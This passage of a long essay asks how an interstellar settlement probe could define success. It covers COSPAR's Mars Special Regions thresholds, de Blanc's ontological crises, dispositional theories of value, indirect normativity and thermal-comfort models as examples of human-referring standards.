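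The 27 members of that group, led by Beaty and colleagues, began by defining "propagate" and "likely". "Propagate" can mean to reproduce or to spread, and they chose reproduction because even microbes that stayed where they landed could confuse later explorers. They didn't think anyone could calculate the probability that a microbe would grow under every Martian condition, so they applied "likely" to geology instead, and asked how likely a place was to become warm and wet enough within a period they set at 100 years. They considered only the top five metres of ground, since a crashing spacecraft of the usual size wouldn't go deeper.

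To set the limits, they looked for the hardiest organism on record. Nobody had seen microbes reproduce below −15 °C. For water they used *water activity*, which measures how available water is to living things. Pure water has a value of 1, seawater 0.98 and water saturated with table salt 0.75. The record low was 0.62, for a yeast growing in a very strong sugar solution. The group added margins and proposed limits of −20 °C and 0.5. A place that would stay below either limit for a century wasn't special.

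The group found no region that was definitely special by this test. The gullies, and a type of terrain that seemed to be related to them, were uncertain, and the group recommended treating uncertain regions as special until someone showed otherwise. A settlement probe would need the opposite default, because assuming that a doubtful place can support life helps protect Mars but would put embryos aboard a probe at risk.

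Later reviews kept both quantities and changed the numbers. A COSPAR colloquium in Rome in 2007 rejected the claim that data were too scarce to tell the regions apart, and recommended a review every two years. Its published findings, in the *Report of the COSPAR Mars special regions colloquium* (2010), count a region as potentially suitable for microbes if it is above −25 °C for even a few hours a year and has a water activity above 0.5. A second group of specialists reported in 2014. The US National Academies and the European Science Foundation reviewed its work in 2015, and COSPAR held another colloquium in Bern that September, which Kminek, Hipkin and colleagues (2016), in *COSPAR Panel on Planetary Protection Colloquium, Bern, Switzerland, September 2015*, reported as a consensus of those who attended. Doran and Olson-Francis, in *COSPAR Work on Limits of Life and Performance/Probability-Based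 Assessment*, set out the sequence of limits:

| Review | Coldest recorded replication | Temperature limit with margin | Lowest recorded water activity | Water-activity limit with margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specialist group, 2006 | −15 °C | −20 °C | 0.62 | 0.5 |
| Rome colloquium, 2007 (published 2010) | −15 °C | −25 °C | 0.61 | 0.5 |
| Second specialist group, 2014 | −18 °C | −23 °C | 0.605 | 0.5 |
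| Academies and European Science Foundation, 2015 | −18 °C | −25 °C | 0.605 | 0.5 |
| Bern colloquium, 2015 | −18 °C | −28 °C | 0.605 | 0.5 |

COSPAR's policy has used the thresholds −28 °C and 0.5 since at least 2021. Both stayed the same when COSPAR restructured the policy (COSPAR, 2024) and in the current version, which its governing bureau approved in November 2025 (COSPAR, 2026).

### Why one limit moved and the other held

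The temperature limit fell by 8 °C between 2006 and 2015. Only 3 °C of that came from a fall in the lowest temperature recorded for life. The other 5 °C came from the reviewers doubling the margin from 5 °C to 10 °C, so most of the change reflected greater caution rather than new evidence about microbes.

A patch of Martian ground that reached −24 °C and had plenty of available water would have counted as ordinary under the 2006 proposal, special after Rome, ordinary again by the 2014 group's figure and special once more in 2015, without any change on Mars. A probe given any one of these thresholds would have applied it exactly, and its classification of the ground would have depended on which committee had met most recently before launch.

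The water-activity limit did much better. Microbiologists had believed for 50 years that no organism could function below 0.605, the value at which a mould from a prune had germinated in 1968. Hallsworth (2019), *Wooden owl that redefines Earth's biosphere may yet catapult a fungus into space*, describes a project, begun in 2001, to beat that record. The team succeeded with a strain of the fungus *Aspergillus penicillioides* that it had swabbed from a pair of wooden owls. The fungus's cells divided after 57 days at a water activity of 0.585, only 0.02 below the old limit.

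COSPAR didn't have to change anything, because 0.585 is still above 0.5. The 2006 group didn't know about the fungus, but had chosen a margin wide enough to cover it. This is the episode's best evidence for fixed numbers, because it shows that a limit set under uncertainty can still work after people learn something new about life.

The margin has shrunk, though, from 0.12 in 2006 to 0.085. It would be only 0.04 if measured from the theoretical minimum of 0.540 that Doran and Olson-Francis cite from a study of how cells build their molecules. Hallsworth points out that hardly anyone had searched systematically for a hardier organism while the old record stood. A limit can look stable for decades because nobody is testing it, and designers should remember that this can also be true of human limits for conditions that few people have experienced.

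A newer result comes from a water activity below the limit itself. For *Growth of microorganisms in a Martian regolith simulant at reduced water activity*, Basapathi Raghavendra, Zorzano and Martin-Torres (2026) heated a desert soil that imitates Martian ground until they could detect no DNA in it. They then kept samples at 30 °C in sealed dishes where the only water came from vapour in the air. At a water activity of 0.34, samples prepared in a cleanroom contained an average of 1.68 billionths of a gram of DNA after 30 days. Control samples at 0.12 never contained any. The researchers call this "consistent with possible replication". They don't propose changing the global limits, since they measured DNA in soil and didn't directly observe growth in a stable liquid. The DNA had also disappeared by day 60.

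If microbes really can reproduce at a water activity of 0.34, the limit of 0.5 is too high by more than its entire margin. Even so, the verdict on present-day Mars would probably not change. Basapathi Raghavendra and colleagues note that water activity at the Martian surface often rises above 0.5, but only at night, when the ground is colder than −83 °C. A region must exceed both limits at the same time to count as special, and these places fall short of the temperature limit by more than 50 °C. A list with one wrong limit can therefore still correctly reject a place that is far from meeting another condition. But when a planet meets every other condition, one badly wrong limit is enough for it to be accepted by mistake.

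### What the review panels did

The numbers made the policy much easier to apply. One expert committee, working only from the phrase "likely to propagate", thought NASA should treat the whole planet as special. The next group applied numerical limits and found only the gullies and related terrain doubtful. Later reviewers mostly disagreed by a few degrees, and could say exactly where. Part of Beaty and colleagues' stated purpose was to get different people to interpret the definition the same way.

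But the numbers never replaced the phrase. COSPAR's policy, as given in *Planetary Protection and Mars Special Regions* (Rettberg, Anesio and colleagues, 2016), still began with a region where organisms from Earth "may be able to replicate", and introduced the limits with "Given current understanding". Reviewers could tell that a number needed correcting because they could compare it with the sentence about organisms. A physical-threshold definition omits that sentence, so a probe with only −28 °C and a water activity of 0.5 in its goal could learn about a hardier fungus and have no reason to think the discovery mattered.

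The panels also noticed evidence that the thresholds for temperature and water activity didn't cover. After the Curiosity rover measured traces of methane in the Martian air, the National Academies advised that a confirmed source of the gas might have to count as a Special Region. Methane could be a sign of water or life. The same review described identifying Special Regions as "problematic", partly because scientists know little about Martian conditions at the scale of a microbe. An average reading can hide a small pocket with very different conditions. The same could happen in a settlement if a heavy gas collected in the lowest rooms.

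COSPAR has sometimes changed what it measures. Its rules for icy moons used to depend on liquid water and now depend on temperature. Some brines stay liquid below −40 °C but hold their water too tightly for any known organism to use. COSPAR explains that a rule based on liquid water alone could therefore lead scientists to protect places where nothing from Earth could grow. A probe with only the old rule would have kept looking for liquid water.

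A fixed threshold can fail when the forecast behind it is wrong. In the early 1960s, planners decided to protect Mars for 20 years because they expected about 100 missions to go there in that time and finish the initial search for life. According to Doran and Olson-Francis, only about 24 missions have reached the vicinity of Mars so far, and only ten have landed softly. COSPAR later switched to a 50-year period that restarts with each launch. A machine following the original figure would have stopped protecting Mars in the 1980s, with most of the exploration still to come. A settlement rule such as "maintain the air supply for 20 years, by which time the settlers will be able to take over" could fail in the same way.

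Practical concerns influenced the panels as well as biologists' findings. NASA asked for numbers because the alternative would have made every landing expensive, and COSPAR's members are now discussing, without consensus so far, whether a more flexible approach based on probabilities could accommodate crewed missions. This makes the history a less clear argument for revising thresholds, since people can change a limit because it has become inconvenient as well as because they know more. A number that no one can alter after launch is at least protected from being changed for convenience.

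A settlement probe would have no review panel at its destination. If the panel met every two years, the probe would miss 66 reviews during the 132.2-year journey to Tau Ceti that Özkural describes. Earth could hold the reviews and transmit the results. This would work well for discoveries about human bodies, but badly for surprises at the destination, because the probe would wait 24 years for an answer. To respond sooner, it would have to do some of the panel's work itself, perhaps through inverse reward design, a method in which an AI treats its written goal as evidence of what its designers wanted.

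### When the probe changes its model of the world

The thresholds discussed so far have had a clear meaning, but a probe that learns a great deal might reach a point where part of its success condition no longer refers to anything it recognises. *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) calls this an *ontological crisis*. Here, an *ontology* is the model that an agent uses to describe and predict its environment. If the designers write the goal in terms of one model, and the agent replaces that model with a better one, the goal may be undefined in the new model. The agent then can't plan until it has resolved the crisis.

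The paper's example is a physical threshold. An agent that believes in classical physics has the goal of keeping a region at a certain temperature, and its designers have defined temperature by the movement of atoms. The agent then adopts a quantum model, which may not contain atoms as clearly defined objects. It is no longer obvious how the agent should tell whether it has succeeded.

Temperature is probably one of the easier cases. Physicists kept using thermometers after quantum theory replaced classical physics, because they could show how temperature arises in the new theory. The number of people looks like the threshold most open to reinterpretation. A designer who writes "at least 110 people" will picture 110 living bodies, but in one of Hein's plans, digital emulations of human minds also travel to the colony. If the probe classifies emulations as people, it might count 110 of them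 aboard a computer as a settlement, and every limit on air and temperature would be irrelevant to them.

Designers can avoid this problem by defining the goal in terms of sensor readings, since the agent's possible inputs stay the same when its model changes. "The pressure gauge shows more than 34.5 kPa" means the same thing however much the agent's model of physics changes. De Blanc finds this unsatisfactory because designers care about the world outside the agent, and a reading is only a proxy for it.

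The paper proposes translating the goal instead. The designers have defined a utility function $U$, which gives a value to each state of the old model, $O_0$. The agent looks for a mapping $\phi$ that takes each state of the new model, $O_1$, to a state of $O_0$, or to several with different probabilities. It can then value any new state by translating it into the old model and applying $U$ there, so the new utility function is $U\circ\phi$.

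To choose $\phi$, the agent also needs a mapping $\psi$ in the other direction, and it tries to make each model able to imitate the other. Suppose that it wants to predict what an action will do in $O_1$. It could predict this directly, or it could translate the present state into $O_0$, predict the result there and translate back. With a good pair of mappings, the two routes give nearly the same answer. If $T^x$ contains the probabilities of moving between states after action $x$, and $A$ the probabilities of each observation in each state, the agent wants

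$$\psi\,T_0^x\,\phi\approx T_1^x,\qquad \phi\,T_1^x\,\psi\approx T_0^x,\qquad A_0\,\phi\approx A_1,\qquad A_1\,\psi\approx A_0$$

It measures each mismatch by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how poorly one probability distribution approximates another, and searches for the mappings with the smallest total divergence.

de Blanc tried this on a corridor. The agent believes that the corridor has four places in a row, and its goal is to stand at the right-hand end. It can step left or right, and can see only whether it is at the left end, at the right end or somewhere between. It then discovers that there are five places. The best mapping after ten runs of the search translated the new places, counted from the left, like this:

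| Place in the new model | Place in the old model |
|---|---|
| First | First |
| Second | Second |
| Third | Second with probability 0.503, third with probability 0.496 |
| Fourth | Third |
| Fifth | Fourth |

The old goal gave a value of 1 to the right-hand end and 0 to everywhere else. The translated goal gives 1 to the new right-hand end and 0 to the other four places, which is what most people would have wanted.

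If the goal had been to stand in the second place from the left, the same mapping would give a value of 1 to the second of the five places and 0.503 to the third. This result is less satisfactory, because a goal that the agent could only meet or miss has become one that it can half meet. The same could happen to a settlement's success condition, and the probe would then need a rule for whether 0.503 of a success was enough to start the births.

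de Blanc is frank about the limits of the method. It is ad hoc, it works only for models with a finite number of states, and the computation becomes impractical for large ones. It assumes that the agent's sensors and possible actions stay the same, whereas a Founder would build new instruments and machines when it arrived. The search also found several different solutions that no small change could improve, so a probe might settle on a poor translation without realising that a better one existed.

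A perfect translation wouldn't fix a bad goal, either. Suppose the probe on the toxic-dust planet discovers the poison and adds it to its model. The old model didn't include the poison. Unless the poison had already changed something the old model did track, such as the number of people alive, the clean planet and the poisonous one would both translate into the same old state, with air, temperature and radiation all in range. The probe would then value them equally and count the settlement as a success, even though it had detected the poison.

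## Success defined by what people would find livable or endorse

If success depends on what people would find livable or endorse, the poison on the toxic-dust planet matters even when a list of physical thresholds omits it. People who knew about the poison wouldn't call the planet livable, so a probe whose success depends on their judgement has a reason to test the dust before it thaws any embryos.

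Designers could have the probe judge success by asking the settlers, watching what they do, predicting what some chosen group would say, or working out what people would say if they knew more and had thought harder. A settlement can pass one of these tests and fail another.

### Four ways to consult people

The simplest version asks the settlers. Take a generation of $N$ settlers, and let $r_i$ be 1 if settler $i$ answers yes to an agreed question, such as whether this is a good place to live, and 0 otherwise. If the designers require a share $\theta$ to approve, then

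$$S_{\text{report}}(x)=\mathbf{1}\left[\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} r_i\ \ge\ \theta\right]$$

The probe only has to record answers, but its designers must specify whom to count. If 30 of 100 settlers die from the dust and 60 of the 70 survivors say yes, approval is 86% among the survivors and 60% among the whole generation. With $\theta=0.8$, the settlement passes only if the designers exclude the dead. The probe also has to wait until the first children are old enough to understand the question, perhaps 18 years after the first birth.

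What people do may be better evidence than what they say. Let $s$ be the share of settlers who stay for a set period although they could leave, and $b$ the average number of children that women choose to have:

$$S_{\text{behaviour}}(x)=\mathbf{1}\left[s\ge\theta_s\ \text{ and }\ b\ge\theta_b\right]$$

The fact that settlers stay is weak evidence that they find a settlement livable if they can't leave. Settlers raised from embryos would have no ship home, so they would stay even in a terrible settlement unless the probe had built somewhere else for them to go. Birth rates are hard to interpret too. Japan, South Korea and most of Europe would fall short of a threshold of 2.1 children per woman, roughly what a population needs to replace itself. The probe would also have to wait for a generation to finish having children before it could measure the rate.

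A prediction doesn't need any settlers. The designers choose a reference group $G$, the people whose judgement counts, and the probe carries a model of them. Let $p_i(x)$ be the probability, according to the model, that person $i$ would call the outcome $x$ livable after reading a description of it. Then

$$S_{\text{predicted}}(x)=\mathbf{1}\left[\frac{1}{|G|}\sum_{i\in G}p_i(x)\ \ge\ \theta\right]$$

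An average approval probability of 0.8 could mean that four-fifths of the group would certainly approve, or that there is an 80% chance everybody would approve and a 20% chance nobody would. Designers who care about the difference would need the probe to model how people's answers vary together.

Idealised judgement replaces each person $i$ with $i^*$, the same person with better information and after careful reflection:

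$$S_{\text{idealised}}(x)=\mathbf{1}\left[\frac{1}{|G|}\sum_{i\in G}p_{i^*}(x)\ \ge\ \theta\right]$$

The only change to the formula is an added star symbol, but the probe now has to model how people change their minds as well as what they think.

| Version | What the probe must observe or model | When it can apply the test |
|---|---|---|
| Settlers' reports | Settlers' answers | Once settlers are old enough to answer |
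| Settlers' behaviour | Who stays or leaves, and how many children people choose to have | After years of free choices |
| Predicted judgement | The outcome, and the opinions of the reference group | At any time, including before the first birth |
| Idealised judgement | The outcome, and how those opinions would change with information and reflection | At any time, including before the first birth |

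The probe must decide whether to start the births before it has any settlers to consult, so only predicted or idealised judgement can guide that decision. The settlers' reports and behaviour could later help it decide whether to expand or change the settlement.

The contented colony counts as a success if the test is what its settlers report. A reference group on Earth would probably reject it after reading an honest description. Idealised judgement could lead to either result, depending on whether the probe idealises the judgement of the settlers or of the people who sent it.

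### Value as a response

Philosophers call a concept *response-dependent* if whether it applies to something depends on how people respond, or would respond, to it. Colour is the usual example. On one view, a tomato is red if it looks red to people with normal eyesight in daylight. A tomato in a dark cupboard is still red, because it would look red if someone took it out. If "livable" works the same way, a habitat can be livable before anyone has lived there.

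*Dispositional theories of value* (Lewis 1999, first published in 1989) defines something of the right kind as a value if and only if we would be disposed to value it under ideal conditions. Lewis lists five questions that this definition raises, and a probe's designers would have to answer versions of all five.

The probe's designers must decide what attitude counts, since being willing to live somewhere is different from being glad that other people do. They must also decide what people are judging, which could be the habitat, the lives in it or the whole history of how the settlers came to be there. The ideal conditions and who "we" are also need specifying. Lewis's last question, about the "if and only if", is whether different things would have been values if we had been disposed differently. Lewis denies that the theory implies this, but admits that it "comes too close for comfort".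 This possibility should worry the designers more, because a probe that raises children can influence what those children are disposed to value.

For Lewis, to value something is to desire to desire it, and conditions are ideal when we have the fullest possible imaginative acquaintance with the thing. A settler who longs for open air but wishes the longing would go away doesn't value open air in this sense. On this view, people can be wrong about what is valuable, although the facts about value depend on their psychology. Lewis called the position "subjectivism with bells and whistles" (quoted in Nolan 2021, *What Would Lewis Do?*).

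People may also differ in what they are disposed to value, even under ideal conditions. Egan (2012), in *Relativist Dispositional Theories of Value*, calls this a recurring problem for theories of this kind. Even if value is relative to groups or individuals, a probe still has to decide whether to start the births, so the formulas above need $\theta$. Lewis's definition gives no basis for choosing 0.5 or 0.95.

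Designers can use human judgement to assess a settlement without believing that the judgement makes it good. Poisonous dust damages lungs whatever anybody thinks of it, but designers only need informed people to be reliable at recognising a bad settlement, much as a doctor's opinion can be good evidence of an illness without causing it.

### Better-informed judges

Roderick Firth's *Ethical Absolutism and the Ideal Observer* (1952) had already proposed that an act is right if an ideal observer would approve of it. This observer knows all the non-moral facts and can imagine them vividly, has no personal stake or passions in the matter, is consistent, and is otherwise a normal person. Smith (1989), written for the same symposium as Lewis's paper, lists Firth's view as a relative of the dispositional theory. A probe using Firth's account would have to model only one judge, though no such person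 has ever existed.

According to Peter Railton's *full-information account*, from 1986, what is good for you is what you would want your actual self to want if you were fully and vividly informed about yourself and your circumstances and made no errors of reasoning. Railton's example is Lonnie, a traveller who feels ill and craves milk. Lonnie is dehydrated, and milk would make his condition worse, so a fully informed Lonnie would want the actual Lonnie to want clear fluids instead.

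In Railton's account, the informed self advises the actual self rather than choosing for itself. The distinction matters for a settlement because someone who loves mountains might refuse to live in an orbiting habitat, yet be happy for a child to be born and grow up there. A probe would therefore get different answers if it asked people whether they would move there or whether they would want the people born there to have that life.

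David Sobel (1994), in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, objected that nobody could be informed in the way these accounts require. How good a life is for someone depends partly on what it is like to live it, and a description may not convey that. The judge would therefore need to experience each of the lives being compared. But someone who has known forests and oceans can't then experience a space habitat as a person who has known nothing else would. Erasing the judge's memory between lives would solve that problem, but the judge would have to remember them all at the end to compare them, and may have no neutral point of view from which to do so.

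Connie Rosati's *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good* (1995) argues that different lives give people different personalities and concerns, which affect what they notice and how they react. A single judge can't have all of these at once. Someone who could absorb every possible life might become so unlike the original person that it would be unclear why that person should accept the judge's verdict.

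These objections weaken a theory of the best life more than they weaken a success condition. The probe only needs to find out whether life in orbit and life in Mexico City are each good enough, not which is better. A judge who could never compare the two could still tell that slow poisoning is unacceptable. But the objections remain strong for lives that are strange without being obviously bad, such as growing up in a third of Earth's gravity among a hundred people and a machine.

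### Handing the question to a procedure

Nick Bostrom popularised the term *indirect normativity* for a related approach to AI in *Superintelligence* (2014). EA Forum's *Indirect normativity* explains that designers using this approach specify what the AI should value by reference to something else, such as what a rational agent would value under idealised conditions, instead of writing the values down directly. Arbital's *Indirect decision theory* gives a version in which the utility of a possible world is how good the author would judge that world to be after an idealised process of reflection, which the designers then have to specify.

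*Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) proposes that an AI predict what all of humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster, were more the people they wished they were, and had grown up further together. The AI would base this prediction on what it knows about the world and on information about people's minds, which could be complete readouts of their brains or approximate models.

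In the essay's simplest example, Fred asks for box A because he thinks it contains a diamond. The diamond is actually in box B, so it is fairly safe to infer that he would want box B. Predicting how Fred would change after years of moral argument with other people is much harder, and Yudkowsky suggests three measures, which he calls ad hoc, for judging how far to trust such a prediction. *Spread* is how unpredictable the wish is, *muddle* is how much it contradicts itself, and *distance* is how hard it would be to explain to the present-day Fred.

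The AI then looks for *coherence*, meaning strong agreement between many people's extrapolated wishes, and acts on it. This differs from averaging votes because a strong, clear preference held by 10% of humanity might, Yudkowsky writes, outweigh a minor, muddled one held by 60%. The output could also be much broader than a decision about one settlement. In the essay's revised version, the AI tries to determine what code humanity would want it to run, and the answer might be something other than an extrapolation of anyone's wishes.

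Two details of Yudkowsky's proposal would be useful in a probe. He wants the AI to need more agreement to bring about something specific than to prevent it, which would make starting the births harder to justify than holding them back. He also wants the AI to leave a problem pending rather than guess when people's wishes are too chaotic to predict, and to call a programmer, suspend itself or shut down safely. At Tau Ceti, a programmer's answer would come too late to help, and the probe could safely suspend itself only before the births.

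In *A formalization of indirect normativity*, Christiano (2012) tried to define a goal of this kind mathematically. The definition starts with a large set of recordings of one person's behaviour or brain. It represents the person as, roughly, the simplest computer program that fits the recordings, and places that program in an imaginary environment with vast computing power and as much time to think as it wants. There the person can study, run simulations and consult copies of themselves before writing down a utility function, which the AI tries to maximise. Running this process would take far more computation than any real machine could perform, but the AI only has to estimate the result.

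Christiano didn't think this was an adequate way to control an AI. He claimed that it was, to his knowledge, the first precisely specified goal that was "not terrible", meaning that pursuing it without any caveats didn't obviously lead to terrible consequences. A probe could use the result as a success condition by accepting any outcome whose utility exceeded a set level. But the recordings would show the person in ordinary situations on Earth, and many programs might fit them but give different answers about a life the person had never imagined.

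### Thermal comfort as a working example

Engineers already define comfortable indoor temperature by how people feel. In Standard 55, which NASA used as a starting point for its own temperature range, the American engineering society ASHRAE (2022) defines thermal comfort as a "condition of mind" in which someone is satisfied with how warm or cool their surroundings are. The standard is meant to identify conditions that suit a majority of the people in a room, and an earlier edition specified at least 80%. Architects can't survey the occupants of an unbuilt building, so engineers predict comfort from things they can measure.

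The Danish engineer Ole Fanger developed the standard way to do this. He used experiments with 1,396 people, mostly students, in rooms where researchers controlled the climate. His model takes air temperature, radiant heat, humidity, air speed, clothing and physical activity, and calculates a *predicted mean vote* (PMV): the average answer that a large group would give on a scale from −3 (cold) through 0 (neutral) to +3 (hot). A second formula converts the vote into the *predicted percentage of dissatisfied* (PPD):

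$$\text{PPD}=100-95\,e^{-0.03353\,\text{PMV}^4-0.2179\,\text{PMV}^2}$$

The model counts anyone who votes ±2 or ±3 as dissatisfied. When the average vote is neutral (0), the formula predicts that 5% of people will be dissatisfied. The figure rises to about 10% at ±0.5, 20% at ±0.85 and 77% at ±2. Since one person in twenty is dissatisfied even at the best possible temperature, no building could meet a success condition that required everyone to be comfortable.

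Fanger thought the same conditions would suit people everywhere. According to the ASHRAE handbook chapter *Thermal Comfort*, he tested people in Copenhagen who had just flown in from the tropics, as well as winter swimmers and workers from cold meat-packing plants. They preferred almost the same temperatures as everybody else.

Surveys in real buildings gave a different picture. de Dear and Brager (2002), in *Thermal comfort in naturally ventilated buildings*, used about 21,000 sets of measurements and answers from 160 office buildings on four continents. Fanger's model did very well at predicting comfortable temperatures in buildings with central air conditioning. In buildings where people opened windows to keep cool, comfort followed the weather outside, and changes in clothing and air speed explained only half of the effect. The researchers fitted a simpler *adaptive model*, where $T_{\text{out}}$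 is the average outdoor temperature in degrees Celsius:

$$T_{\text{comfort}}=0.31\,T_{\text{out}}+17.8$$

In a month that averages 10 °C outside, the comfortable indoor temperature is 20.9 °C. In a month that averages 30 °C, it is 27.1 °C, just above the top of NASA's range. Most people should accept anything within 3.5 °C of these figures.

Fanger and a colleague replied that people in hot countries might be less active at work than the surveys assumed. De Dear and Brager calculated that activity would have to be about 20% lower than the estimates to explain the gap in a typical tropical building. They thought this unrealistic, as it was twice the correction Fanger had suggested. They hypothesized instead that people who control their windows and experience more varied temperatures develop different expectations. Those expectations had limits, since people typically voted "slightly warm"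 where the average indoor temperature was around 30 °C.

ASHRAE added the adaptive model to its standard in 2004 as an option for naturally ventilated buildings. In 2017 it dropped PPD because field studies had found that the formula's predictions were only weakly related to the share of people actually dissatisfied. Both times, engineers changed how they predicted comfort but kept their definition of it, much as COSPAR's reviewers did with Special Regions. A probe whose definition of success refers to human judgement could do the same when settlers' answers contradicted its model.

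### The case for human judgement

The strongest reason to define success by people's judgement is that people care about more things than designers can list. Yudkowsky argues that if human motivation has hundreds of components and designers write only ten into an AI's moral rules, the AI will disregard the rest, even if it follows those ten perfectly. In a settlement, the neglected components might include privacy, daylight and the chance to meet someone new. A person reading about life in the settlement would notice a lack of privacy even if no one had set a minimum for it.

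Defining success by what people would endorse also changes what the probe has reason to find out. Suppose the probe thinks there is a 10% chance that the dust is poisonous, and that informed people would accept the planet if the dust were clean and reject it otherwise. The chance of their approval is then 0.9. If the designers require 0.95, the probe shouldn't start the births yet, but a reliable test of the dust could show whether people would approve. If success were defined by a list of physical thresholds that omitted the poison, the probe would gain nothing by running the test. But defining success by human judgement can't make the probe think of testing the dust.

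People can also recognise that the orbiting habitat is a good home for those aboard, even if the designers were thinking only of planets. The thin-air planet should pass as well, but idealised judgement handles this case better than a simple prediction of people's responses. Many people would refuse at once on reading that the air pressure was a third of Earth's, but they would be less likely to refuse if they understood that the air contained plenty of oxygen.

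### Predicting people far from home

All these advantages depend on the probe's model of people, and the comfort formulas show how such a model can fail. For Mars, where the average temperature is about −60 °C, the adaptive model gives an absurd comfortable indoor temperature of −0.8 °C. The committee that revised Standard 55 anticipated this sort of misuse and banned using the model when the outdoor average is below 10 °C or above 33 °C. But above 33 °C, users have to go back to Fanger's model, which de Dear and Brager had already found unreliable in warm, naturally ventilated buildings.

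The adaptive model can't be applied to the orbiting habitat because there is no outdoor air. Fanger's model can, since it uses only indoor conditions, but its results might be inaccurate. It accounts for heat that air carries away from the body, and if the habitat didn't spin, warm air wouldn't rise as it does on Earth. The software company SimScale notes that Standard 55 covers healthy adults at altitudes of up to 3,000 metres, where the air pressure is about 70 kPa. The standard therefore doesn't cover the thin-air planet, where the pressure is 33 kPa, or any nursery.

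Predicting how people will feel is difficult even in ordinary buildings. *Analysis of the accuracy on PMV* (Cheung, Schiavon and colleagues, 2019) compared Fanger's model with 56,771 votes from around the world and found that it put people in the right one of seven categories only 34% of the time. About 41% of the votes were "neutral", so predicting "neutral" for everyone would have done better. Fanger designed the model to predict a group's average vote, so comparing averages is a fairer test, but the model matched them only near neutral. When it predicted "hot", the average vote was between "slightly warm" and "warm", so a probe using the model would tend to reject places that people would tolerate.

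More data about each person would help, but a probe can't collect data from settlers who haven't been born. It could try to predict their preferences from those of similar people on Earth. Hirsch, Ceplak and colleagues (2026), in *Replication of Thermal Comfort Cohort Models*, tested that idea on answers about whether people wanted to be "cooler", "warmer" or have "no change". They used one dataset of 20 people and another of 72, grouping people by personality and background or by their past answers. On a measure that weighted the three answers equally, every group-based model had a lower median score than random guesses that matched how common each answer was. A model for one individual needs 60 to 200 answers from that person before its predictions become stable.

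This is weaker evidence against defining success by human judgement than it might seem, because the distinction between "slightly cool" and "neutral" is finer than the one between a livable habitat and an unlivable one. A model that fails at the first could still succeed at the second. But engineers can correct their comfort models against more than 100,000 records, and there are no records from people who grew up around another star.

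Designers could tell the probe to withhold judgement whenever a settlement is too unlike the conditions in its data, as Yudkowsky proposes for cases where people's wishes are unpredictable. With a strict limit, the probe might approve only close copies of places where people already live. A fixed list of thresholds also works best for those places.

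## Whose judgement counts, and at what time

Even a probe that could predict people's opinions perfectly would need to know whose opinions to predict. The people who launch it, the people on Earth when it arrives and the settlers may disagree about the same place. They may also mean different things by "livable", which has at least three ordinary meanings.

### Three senses of "livable"

In the weakest sense, a place is livable if people can survive there. For a settlement, that means living long enough to raise children who live to raise their own. In a stronger sense, people must be able to live decently, with enough rest, space, company and freedom. The word can also mean that people would choose to stay even if they could leave.

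People need to survive to have a decent life, but they may choose to stay in a place that doesn't offer one. In a hypothetical town built in tunnels, children start working twelve-hour shifts at age ten and most people die at about fifty, but hardly anyone would leave because their families and friends are all there. A space station above the town has good medicine and comfortable homes, but only 110 residents. Most of its young adults would take the first ship out because they have already met everyone.

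| | Tunnel town | Space station |
|---|---|---|
| Can people survive? | Yes | Yes |
| Can they live decently? | No | Yes |
| Would they choose to stay? | Yes | No |

A probe that tested for survival would accept both places, one that tested for decency would accept only the station, and one that tested for willingness to stay would accept only the tunnels. The designers therefore have to specify the question as well as the group that answers it. Doctors from different centuries would probably agree about who is surviving but could disagree widely about what makes a childhood decent, so the choice of group matters most when the probe tests for decency.

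### Three groups of judges

The designers know the people alive at launch best, because they can interview them, show them plans and record their objections. But those people's ideas would be more than a century old by the time the probe used them. Özkural estimates a flight of 132 years. A probe arriving today after a flight that long would have left in 1894, a year after New Zealand became the first self-governing country to let women vote in national elections. Its designers' idea of a well-run colony would probably have denied women the vote.

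People on Earth when the probe arrives would have more recent ideas, but the probe couldn't consult them in time. To use their judgement, it would have to predict how opinion on Earth had changed since the last message it received.

The settlers have to live with the result and know it at first hand. Sobel's objection that nobody can judge a life without having lived it supports giving weight to their judgement. But before they are born, the probe can only forecast what they will say, and the forecast depends partly on how it plans to raise them.

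The designers also have to decide whether the standard may change. Let $J_t(x)$ be 1 if the reference group, as it is at time $t$, would judge the outcome $x$ livable, and 0 otherwise, with $t=0$ at launch. A *fixed reference* always uses the judgement of people as they are at launch, and a *moving reference* uses the judgement of people at the time of the test:

$$S_{\text{fixed}}(x,t)=J_0(x)\qquad\qquad S_{\text{moving}}(x,t)=J_t(x)$$

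### "As we actually are"

Philosophers faced this choice when discussing Lewis's definition of value, which comes uncomfortably close to implying that different things would have been good if we had been disposed differently. In *Why Response-Dependence Theories of Morality Are False*, Koons (2003) quotes a passage in which Lewis imagines that under ideal conditions we would have valued "seasickness and petty sleaze above all else".

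A common remedy is to *rigidify* the definition, or tie it permanently to one set of people. Something is then good if we, *as we actually are*, would value it. Petty sleaze would still be worthless in the imagined world, because only the judgement of people in the real world counts. A fixed reference does the same for a probe by tying the definition to the judgement of people as they are at the launch date.

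Lewis thought that this remedy made the worry harder to express without removing it. Suppose that one team launches in 2200 and another in 2300, and that both write "livable to people as we actually are" into their probes. Each team has fixed a different standard, and we can't tell from the words which team had the better judgement. Rigidifying a standard protects it from later change but doesn't show that it was right.

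*The Case against Evaluative Realism* (López de Sa, 2006) supports leaving the definition flexible. López de Sa thinks that if everybody's sense of humour changed so much that *The Simpsons* no longer amused anyone, most people would say it was no longer funny, rather than that everyone was failing to notice how funny it was. He treats "comfortable" the same way and argues, more controversially, that "good" belongs with them. "Livable" is partly like "comfortable", so if settlers come to like bright red light and small rooms, a probe has little reason to insist on what people liked at launch.

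Torture is the usual counterexample to a flexible definition. Vallentyne (1995), in *Response-Dependence, Rigidification, and Objectivity*, points out that such a definition would make torture for fun permissible in any society that approved of it, and calls this the problem of "depraved reactions". A rigid definition avoids the problem, but according to Vallentyne, it no longer depends on people's responses in any interesting way. He compares it with defining water as whatever has the chemical structure of the clear stuff in our rivers. The rivers help us pick out H₂O, but water is then H₂O even in a world whose rivers contain something else.

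By the same reasoning, a fixed human-referring definition is more like a list of physical thresholds than it first appears. People at launch respond to features of a place, such as its air, noise and privacy. A fixed definition picks out the combinations of features those people would accept, and these stay the same however anybody feels later. In principle, someone could list them all, though the list would be enormous. Unlike NASA's list, the definition also covers features that nobody wrote down, such as the toxic dust.

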